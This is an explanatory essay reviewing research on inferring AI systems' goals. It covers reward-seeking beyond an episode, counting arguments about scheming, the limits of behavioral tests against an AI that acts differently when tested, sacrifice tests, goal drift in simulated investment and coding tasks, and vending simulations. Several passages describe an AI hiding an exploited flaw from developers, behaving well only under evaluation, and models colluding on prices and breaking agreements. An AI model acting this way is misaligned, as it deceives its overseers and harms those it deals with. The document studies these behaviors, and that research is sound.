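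What happens next depends on whether episodes affect one another. Suppose that after each task, a separate episode rewards the AI for describing honestly what it did. An AI that wants reward for all its copies may hide a flaw it exploited so that its developers don't fix it, but it then loses the reward for honesty. Similarly, when several copies work on the same program and each is rewarded for its own part, a copy that stops to help another does less of its own work. Both cases resemble the choice between taking 1 and giving 10. Policy gradient training discourages giving, and so discourages the wider interest in reward that motivates it.

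Such choices don't come up in isolated episodes. A coding task that starts from a fresh copy of the files and leaves nothing behind offers no way to help another episode, so both kinds of reward-seeker do the same work and earn the same reward. According to the analysis, most current training uses isolated episodes, but that is likely to change as developers train more systems in groups.

If training episodes do interact, an AI that seeks reward beyond its own episode may lose that wider interest or learn to set it aside during training. Losing it takes only a small change, because the AI still aims at reward and only whose reward it counts is different. Setting it aside requires the AI to understand the training pressure and consistently plan around it, but an AI that does this is more likely to pass the developers' checks. The wider interest might also spread once the AI is in use, if copies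 leave notes for one another.

For AI systems in the near future, the author tentatively assigns a probability of 55 percent to on-episode reward-seeking, 25 percent to beyond-episode reward-seeking that adapts itself to training, and 20 percent to beyond-episode reward-seeking that doesn't. The author favors the first because they expect some interaction between episodes, doubt that near-future systems will be good at protecting their goals, and think that these systems' sense of self is easy to change. The percentages are personal judgments. They assume an AI is one of these three types, so they don't estimate how likely it is to seek reward in the first place.

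*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses a simplified picture of training in which a motive gains influence if the actions it leads to earn reward. Three kinds of motive do equally well in this picture: a desire for reward or something closely tied to it, a desire for some distant outcome that the AI could promote by being deployed, and a patchwork of narrow motives that together happen to produce the best-scoring behavior. Which kind an AI develops depends on other influences, such as what it learned from human writing and how much computation each motive takes. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the picture leaves out the AI's own reflection, which might be the main influence.

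### Can we count the goals?

Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for an AI that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and was trained by standard methods on long, varied real-world tasks. A central reason is that many long-term goals would give an AI a motive to score well in training, while a goal that leads to a high score without scheming has to be much more specific. Carlsmith also gives reasons to think scheming is less likely. Training might change an AI's goals even if it scores well, scheming might never bring it the power it hoped for, and the extra planning might lower its score.

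Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute the inference from "there are more such goals" to "such a goal is likely". They apply the same reasoning to a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost every function that gets the 992 examples right gives wrong answers to nearly all the others. Based on this count, we would expect the network to fail on new problems, but it generalized to them. Training can also reach bad solutions. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on others, and found them close to the networks that ordinary training produces.

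Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor any. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, from 2026, illustrates this with a classic puzzle about drawing a random line across a circle. The probability that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a distance along a radius and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint. It is at least as unclear what choosing a goal at random means.

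In the discussion that followed Belrose and Pope's essay, some defenders of the counting argument replied that it should count settings of a network's parameters rather than functions. Many different settings can produce the same simple function, so this count gives simple functions more weight and no longer predicts that networks will fail on new problems. A critic in the same discussion asked what the counting still contributes once simplicity supplies the weights. It seems to contribute very little, since the argument then depends on whether long-term goals are simpler than short-term ones for networks under real training, which requires evidence about networks to answer.

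Carlsmith answered the essay by imagining a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all we know about Bob is that he ate at one of them, it seems reasonable to give a Chinese restaurant a high probability. Learning that Bob recently went golfing, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, should barely change that probability. Similarly, the success of networks at addition should change our view of scheming only if both depend on the same tendency in training.

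The comparison is partly fair. New addition problems closely resemble old ones, and an AI that wants coins for ten minutes will be as good at collecting them in a new ten-minute task as one that wants them forever. Success on such tasks is evidence that training produces general skills, but it doesn't distinguish between these two goals. However, the comparison also assumes that we know as little about training as we do about Bob. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives counts some weight when we know little, and less weight the further they are from how training works. Its author points out in the discussion that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would also give it legs, yet evolution produced legs easily.

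As evidence about training, Belrose and Pope note that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a scheming AI would have to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it was free to act. This argument is weaker against beyond-episode goals in general than against scheming, because an AI that wants coins forever and keeps collecting them never has to change its behavior.

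They also doubt that an AI has a precise inner goal that training could get wrong. A frog snaps at flies, which are usually also small black dots, and evolution doesn't determine which of the two the frog is "really" after. They think it is enough for the frog, or the AI, to behave well in all the situations it is likely to meet. Developers still face the difficulty, because if an AI will be at work for years, it has to behave well years from now, whether or not we describe its behavior in terms of goals.

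Encouragingly, a little variety in training can have a large effect. In CoinRun, putting the coin in random places in only a couple of percent of training levels was enough to stop the agent from ignoring it. A similar fix for beyond-episode goals would require training situations in which the short and long goals lead to different actions within the episode.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, which also criticizes the counting argument, claims only that rejecting it removes a common reason to expect scheming, without proving scheming impossible. That conclusion is better because a very low probability requires strong evidence that training works against goals that lead to scheming, and the weakness of an argument for such goals doesn't provide it.

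### What passing a test can establish

Arguments about training leave this probability uncertain, and Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that behavioral tests of the finished system can't settle the matter either. The paper's central idea is *normative indistinguishability*, where two different hypotheses about an AI's values give exactly the same probabilities for everything the testers can observe.

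The theorem assumes that the test covers only finitely many possible interactions, that the AI's behavior may depend on cues that are more common in tests than in use, and that two hypotheses agree on every tested interaction but disagree on some others. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the testers' inputs and of the AI's responses. If the two hypotheses give the same response probabilities at every point in the test, these products are equal, so no way of scoring the records can distinguish the hypotheses.

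The conclusion follows almost entirely from the last premise, which already states that the two hypotheses agree throughout the test. The premise about cues isn't needed, since the same proof applies to two watering robots that don't know they are being watched and would differ only in a frost. The theorem also doesn't show how probable the bad hypothesis is. If training made it a million times less likely than the good one, the test still couldn't distinguish them, but there would be little reason to worry.

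The paper uses a simulation of agents crossing a bridge over lava to show how cues can affect an agent's behavior. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts in use. One agent always takes the safe path, and another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. The table shows how often each failed in 100,000 runs.

| Agent | Failures in the test layouts | Failures in use |
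|---|---|---|
| Always takes the safe path | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut when guardrails are missing | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Only runs without guardrails could have revealed the difference, and a few would have been enough. Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much an AI's behavior can differ between testing and use. The limit depends on I, the amount of information, in nats, that the AI's observations carry about whether it is being tested or used, assuming that both are equally likely beforehand. The probability of any response can differ between the two by at most √(2I). With I = 0.005, the largest possible difference is 10 percentage points, and from I = 0.5 upward the formula allows any difference. Making tests resemble real use therefore limits how misleading they can be. A large I doesn't mean that the AI knows it is in a test, because I covers everything the AI observes,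 including ordinary differences between testers' and users' questions.

To show that a real language model can follow a rule of this kind, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced normal use. The model did this perfectly on new prompts. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and in two thirds of cases it gave neither label. Santos-Grueiro argues that because about 1,500 examples were enough to teach the rule, we can't rely on training to exclude such rules for being too complicated. But the examples taught the rule explicitly, so the result is little evidence that ordinary training would produce such a rule.

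### Three reasons why good behavior may not last

People who doubt that good behavior in tests will continue may be making different claims, each of which needs its own premise. They may think that the record is too short, that the test conditions are too narrow, or that the system behaves well because it is being tested.

| Claim | What has to be true | Example with a robot | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
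| The record is too short | The candidate goals lead to the same behavior until after the record ends | It waters until the season ends, or forever | Watching for longer, or bringing the end of the season forward |
| The conditions are too narrow | The goals lead to different behavior in a situation that the tests leave out | It would protect its plant from frost, or leave it outside | Testing in a frost |
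| It behaves well because of the test | Something reveals the test, and the robot would behave differently without it | It waters only while the camera's light is on | Switching off the light |

The first two claims assume nothing about what the system knows, so they can be true even of a thermostat. They also cover unintended concealment through preparation or delay. Santos-Grueiro's theorem supports both claims, but not the claim that a particular system behaves well because of the test. That claim is causal, so evidence for it has to come from comparing the system's behavior with and without signs of a test.

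Even then, the dependence may be accidental. For example, the robot's pump might share a power supply with the camera's light. To conclude that the robot waters *in order to* do well in the test, an observer would also need evidence that it has a goal that good results would further. People disagree even about how well current AI systems recognize tests. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), by someone who builds such tests full time, argues that leading models are not very aware of being tested and that people sometimes mistake other behavior for this awareness.

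An AI can behave well for the sake of a test without having a long-term goal. An on-episode reward-seeker behaves well whenever it expects a score, and stops caring about the outcome when the episode ends. Conversely, an AI with a long-term goal, such as wanting gold coins over all time, may never have considered that anyone is testing it.

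## Tests that separate short-term from long-term aims

An observer who can arrange an agent's circumstances can create a situation in which its possible goals would lead to different behavior, rather than wait for one to arise. For example, ending the season at step 13 would reveal more about the watering robot's goals than watching it for another thousand steps of summer. Experimenters have used this approach on people, learning algorithms and, more recently, language models that run simulated businesses for months.

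### Random stopping

Suppose that a die decides after each round of a game whether there will be another. If the game continues with probability d, round 2 takes place with probability d, round 3 with probability d², and so on. The expected number of rounds is therefore

1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d)

If each round has a probability d = 3/4 of being followed by another, the players can expect four rounds. At the start of every later round they can still expect four, including that one, so they never know that a round is the last. A reward t rounds away is worth dᵗ times as much as one now, because dᵗ is the probability that the round takes place. By choosing d, the experimenter sets the discount factor instead of having to guess it.

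Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) compared this rule with games of a known length. In the experiment, 390 students played a prisoner's dilemma for money. In one version, each player earned 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 100 and the cooperator earned 10. Defecting always earns more points in a single round, so a player who cares only about points has a reason to cooperate only if the partner can retaliate later. Nobody met the same partner in more than one game.

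The table shows how often players cooperated, leaving out the first three games under each rule, when they were still learning.

| Round | Random stopping, d = 3/4 | Exactly four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 35% |
| 2 | 41% | 22% |
| 3 | 39% | 19% |
| 4 | 35% | 11% |

In games of only one round, players cooperated about 10 percent of the time, so those who knew that round 4 was the last treated it much like a one-round game. They also cooperated less in round 1 than players who didn't know which round would be the last. Both groups could expect four rounds, so the lack of a known last round can explain that difference, while the length of the game can't.

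The results also matched the theory's finer predictions. Suppose both players follow the *Grim* strategy, which is to cooperate until someone defects and then to defect forever. With d = 1/2, continued cooperation is worth an average of 65/(1 − 1/2) = 130 points. Defecting at once is worth 100 points now and an average of 35 from later rounds, or 135 in total, so defecting is better. In a second version of the game, each player earned 75 points for mutual cooperation and 45 for mutual defection. Cooperating was then worth 150 points and defecting 145, so cooperating was better. With d = 1/2, both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds in the first version and 19 percent in the second.

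Random stopping can show that an agent takes later rounds into account, but not what it wants from them. Dal Bó points out that two players who cooperate throughout may be following Grim or may always cooperate. The test is also little help in identifying aims outside the game, since a student saving for a house and one who wants lunch both need points. An announced end should affect an agent less if it has something to protect after the last round, but the same is true if it acts out of habit.

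Experience with the game also affects how people play. In the random-stopping group's single-round games, 26 percent of players cooperated in the first game and 5 percent in the tenth. Testing each player only once would have overestimated how many cooperate when no further rounds follow. Similarly, an AI system that ignores an announced last step may have an aim that extends beyond it, or may not have understood the announcement.

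### Giving up reward now for reward later

Carlsmith's choice between taking 1 and giving 10 to the next day's agent is a *sacrifice test*. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built an early sacrifice test to find out which training methods produce agents that make such sacrifices when their designers want them to consider only the present. In their test, the agent cooperates or defects at each step, and its reward also depends on what it did at the previous step.

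| Previous step | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so an agent that learned as intended would defect.

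With ordinary policy-gradient training, the agents almost never cooperated. When Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training* with large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. This method trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. Cooperation emerged even when the program compared agents after every step and judged them only on their latest reward. An agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so its latest reward tends to be higher and the program copies it. Q-learning agents can learn to cooperate even without a population.

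To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues moved each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent benefited from its sacrifice. Cooperation fell to nearly the original level, although it still reached 20 percent with ten agents and very frequent comparisons. The remedy didn't work in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender.

These agents cooperated without having any aim. Each was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. It had no memory and could not observe its surroundings or represent a future reward. The sacrifice is good evidence that training rewarded cooperation across steps, but it isn't evidence that the agent was planning. A useful follow-up test for a more capable agent would be to tell it that someone else will receive the later reward. If it was making the sacrifice for its own later benefit,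 it should stop.

Researchers can also ask language models about such trade-offs directly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes a set of questions called "myopic-reward", about choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. One instruction tells the model to answer as someone who wants immediate gratification, and another as someone who values long-term benefits. This is useful for producing contrasting answers, but a model that picks the patient option on instruction shows only that it can identify that option. The rewards are also hypothetical, so the model gives up nothing by choosing to wait.

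### Choosing the most informative situation

A sacrifice test separates two kinds of goal that the experimenter has thought of in advance. When there are thousands of candidates, a program can work out which situation to try next. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, do this for LTLf formulas. Their program learns from a teacher who knows the goal and can judge whether a given trace is acceptable. It works as follows:

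1. It lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the traces labeled so far, and takes one of the smallest as its current guess.
2. It picks a rival from the list and looks for a trace on which the guess and the rival disagree. If there is none, the two are equivalent and it drops the rival.
3. It asks the teacher about that trace. Either answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas, and often many others.
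4. It repeats this until no rival is left.

In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. The program's current guess requires only that a delivery follow every pickup, while a competing guess also rules out a second pickup before the delivery. The program therefore submits "pickup, pickup, deliver" to the teacher, whose rejection refutes the current guess.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher. When the program compared its guess with every rival, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs. After an initial sample of about ten traces, it needed 6.2 questions on average when any trace was allowed, and 2.5 when the traces had to be possible in a particular environment, such as a simulated taxi. For the largest targets, the list contained up to 5.1 million formulas, and the program needed about 21 labeled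 traces in total. Repeatedly halving a list that long would take about 22 answers to reach a single formula, though many of the formulas were equivalent.

Choosing the situation can matter far more than collecting more data. Another version of the program compared its guess with only three rivals at a time and stopped when none of them led to a new question. It settled on a wrong formula 135 times in the environments. When Roy and Huang tried to expose these errors with random runs, 60 runs exposed 3 of them and 300 runs exposed 21. The remaining wrong formulas disagreed with the target on at most 0.2 percent of random runs, so an observer could watch for a long time without seeing any difference.

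The watering robot's observer has no teacher, but can set up a situation and see what the robot does. Ending the season would distinguish "water every third step until the season ends" from "water infinitely often", and removing the plant might distinguish a robot that wants a harvest from one that follows a schedule. These tests give less information than a teacher's answer, because one run shows only what the robot did, not which other runs would also have satisfied its goal.

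Some candidates also can't be told apart in the available environment. In the taxi simulation, "reach the destination with the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then reach the destination with the passenger" fit the same runs, because no delivery can happen without a pickup. The true goal must also be among the candidates. Roy and Huang gave the program a size limit just above the target's size, which an outside observer wouldn't know. When they also gave it false hints and let it discard formulas that didn't match the hints, it found the target in as few as 43 of 80 runs.

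In one of those failures, the target was the recurrence goal GF a, the false hint was F a, and the program returned FG a. GF a and FG a are very different over endless traces, but in LTLf, under Roy and Huang's definitions, they disagree only about a trace with no steps. Distinguishing queries are therefore a good way to choose between finite goals, or between an endless goal and one that ends soon. But telling a robot that keeps to its watering schedule forever from one that stops after a billion steps would take a run of more than a billion steps, which is impractical.

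### Looking inside the agent

When an agent fails to reach a goal, an observer can't always tell whether it lacked the goal or the ability. Everitt and colleagues therefore tested the relevant abilities separately. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues instead tried to read the agent's beliefs from the numbers inside its network. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, text maps of grids with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time.

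The model's moves became less accurate as the task got harder. On the smallest grids, 7 × 7, 97 percent of its moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 79 percent on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. The model also reliably fetched a key when a locked door blocked its way. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it collected the key 67 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, but an observer who saw only these runs might conclude that it wanted keys.

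To recover the model's internal map of the grid, researchers trained a *probe*, a small network that predicts the contents of each square from the larger model's internal activity. The probe was right about roughly 70 percent of squares. It was imprecise about the positions of the model and the goal, but its best guesses were on average less than two squares off. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58 percent would have been correct on the recovered map. Many of the mistakes therefore seem to come from a wrong map rather than a missing goal.

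The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Overall, the model's moves fit the recovered map 82.5 percent of the time but fit the real grid about 87 percent of the time. The recovered map fit better than the real grid when Arghal and colleagues allowed up to ten possible positions for the model and the goal, but allowing more positions makes it easier for any move to count as correct. They also changed the model's internal activity directly, but this affected its choice of move only when they changed every layer at once, at certain points in the text. The probe shows that information about the goal is present, but not that the model uses it in the form the probe finds.

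The experimenters used a second probe to look for plans. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66 percent of the time, up from 42 percent before the reasoning. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. These longer predictions were more accurate before the model reasoned, which suggests that reasoning concentrated the model's activity on the next step. The model seems to have had a stable aim, which the experimenters gave it, and a rough plan for reaching it. Every run ended at the goal square or at a step limit, so the experiment provides no evidence about aims that extend further.

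### Goal drift

In longer tasks, an agent may gradually stop following its assigned goal, which researchers call *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The instructions told a language model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. Over 30 trading quarters, the model received news and emails that favored the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score is how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that the model put into stocks serving its assigned goal. If the share falls from 80 to 60 percent, the score is 0.2.

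When a short instruction asked for profit, the four models ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" removed nearly all the drift. A simple reminder would hardly have such a large effect on a model that had acquired a strong aim of its own. It seems more likely that the short instruction left it unclear how much weight to give the emails.

In a harder version, the models were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no more of the wrong stocks than in its undisturbed runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments), but it sometimes failed to sell a few of the stocks it already owned. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters.

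Arike and colleagues tested two explanations for the drift, distance from the instructions and copying of past behavior, by changing what came before the switch. If distance were the cause, replacing the earlier quarters with one repeated token should have caused just as much drift, but it caused much less. When they instead replaced the model's earlier responses with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such responses. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their own past behavior, though most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

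The watering robot's recording doesn't affect what it does next, but a language model reads its own earlier actions before choosing the next one, which complicates the idea of watching an agent for longer. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), newer models running the same investment fund all kept to the goal for 30 quarters. When they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. For the models that didn't consistently recover, 30 quarters of good behavior had done little to predict how they would act after a bad history.

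The same copying can look like commitment to a goal. In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its original instructions to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing profit. They may not have detected the new instructions, but an observer who saw only the trades would call this a stable aim. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal.

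Drift can also reveal preferences that a model had before the task began. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and twelve programming tasks in random order, with code comments arguing against the rule. One rule was to save time by skipping a security check. GPT-5 mini followed it at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. It drifted much less when the rule required the check and the comments argued for speed. If the model had merely been losing track of its instructions, it should have drifted about as much in both cases, so Saebo and colleagues conclude that it values security more strongly.

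That conclusion is plausible, but some of the comments claimed to come from security reviewers or legal departments. An agent that obeyed them may have been revising its view of what its employer wanted. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls this an open problem, because testers still have no standard criterion for separating drift from reasonable adaptation.

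Drift scores also combine different failures. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes *commitment drift*, in which the intention disappears from the text the model is working with, from *binding drift*, in which the intention remains but the model loses track of what it refers to. A robot with commitment drift would stop watering, while one with binding drift would water the wrong plant. Either robot would fail at its original goal without necessarily having acquired a new one.

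The simplest case is a goal with a number in it, such as "water four times", because an outside program can count the completed actions. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tests whether agents keep working until they have completed the requested quantity, and finds that high counts remain difficult even for stronger agents. An agent might stop early because it doesn't care about the remainder, but a miscount would look the same.

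### Running a business for a simulated year

Business simulations give an agent one broad goal and many opportunities to lose track of it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, created by the company Andon Labs, in which a language model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. The main score is an average over five runs.

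In an earlier trial with a real vending machine, Futurism reports, an AI running a newspaper's kiosk started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. These purchases fit no obvious long-term aim, so incoherence or persuasion by customers explains them better than a hidden goal does.

By the summer of 2026, the leading models no longer failed in this way. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements,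 far more than its rivals.

The broken agreements served the profit that the test rewards, so they aren't signs of drift. They don't show a short horizon either, because a price agreement resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a patient player will also defect if it expects the others not to notice or to defect anyway. The longer run showed a fairly stable pursuit of profit within the simulated year. To find out whether the models were planning for the end of that year, Andon Labs could compare these runs with ones that stop at random times.

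*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) presents a simulation that makes the cause of a failure easier to find. A model spends 90 days buying fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler. If deliveries to a restaurant fall 10 percent short for three weeks, the restaurant eventually cuts its orders by two thirds. The model can prevent this by buying emergency supplies at about two and a half times the normal price. Each morning starts a new conversation, so the model has only its standing instructions, the business records and what it wrote in a notebook.

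The final score includes a penalty for future orders the business has lost, so a model can't improve it by neglecting customers in the last weeks. Each business also comes in a version where shortfalls don't drive customers away. The two versions look identical on the first day, but a model that responds to the delayed loss of customers should later behave differently in them.

Bansal and colleagues ran 16 leading models 859 times. A fixed buying rule earned $6,412 per quarter, and only three models earned more on average.

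| Buyer | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Program with perfect knowledge of the future | $16,923 |
| Program following an expert's rules | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-scoring model | −$8,667 |

A closer analysis of nine of the models found that they often did not act on what they wrote. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60 percent of that amount. Shortfalls drove customers away in 323 runs. The models connected falling orders with their own shortfalls in 69 of those, and in only 12 of the 69 did they also protect all their customers within three days. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs but never acted on it in time.

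In the comparison between matched businesses, the models increased their protection of customers from day 14 to day 88 by an average of only 1.5 percentage points more when neglect had delayed consequences than when it didn't. Bansal and colleagues could not rule out chance as the explanation for the difference in any of the nine models. Claude Fable 5.1 increased its protection more in the version without those consequences. Two models already protected nearly all their customers by day 14, so the comparison could miss anything they had learned earlier. An observer who saw only the other models' steady increase might have mistaken it for foresight.

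The models kept operating the business and often understood what was wrong, but didn't reliably change their orders in response, so these runs show neither a new goal nor a complete loss of coherence. The notebooks suggest that the models were concerned about next month but failed to act on that concern. When GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote that they should restock, they raised their orders in only 8 of 50 cases. Bansal and colleagues replayed those episodes with the restocking orders placed, and the value of the business rose by 1.3 to 2.7 percent of sales. An observer who inferred a discount factor from the orders alone would probably conclude that the models cared little about next month.

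They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, by letting it continue from situations in the recorded runs. On a business it had never seen, it withdrew protection from customers about once per quarter, compared with almost six times before training. The share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25 to 8 percent, but the average gain in profit was too uncertain to count as an improvement. Its ability to recognize that empty shelves hide lost sales barely changed, from 84.7 to 85.6 percent. The training may have made the model value later customers more, or only made it act more consistently on a concern it already had, and its orders would look much the same in either case.
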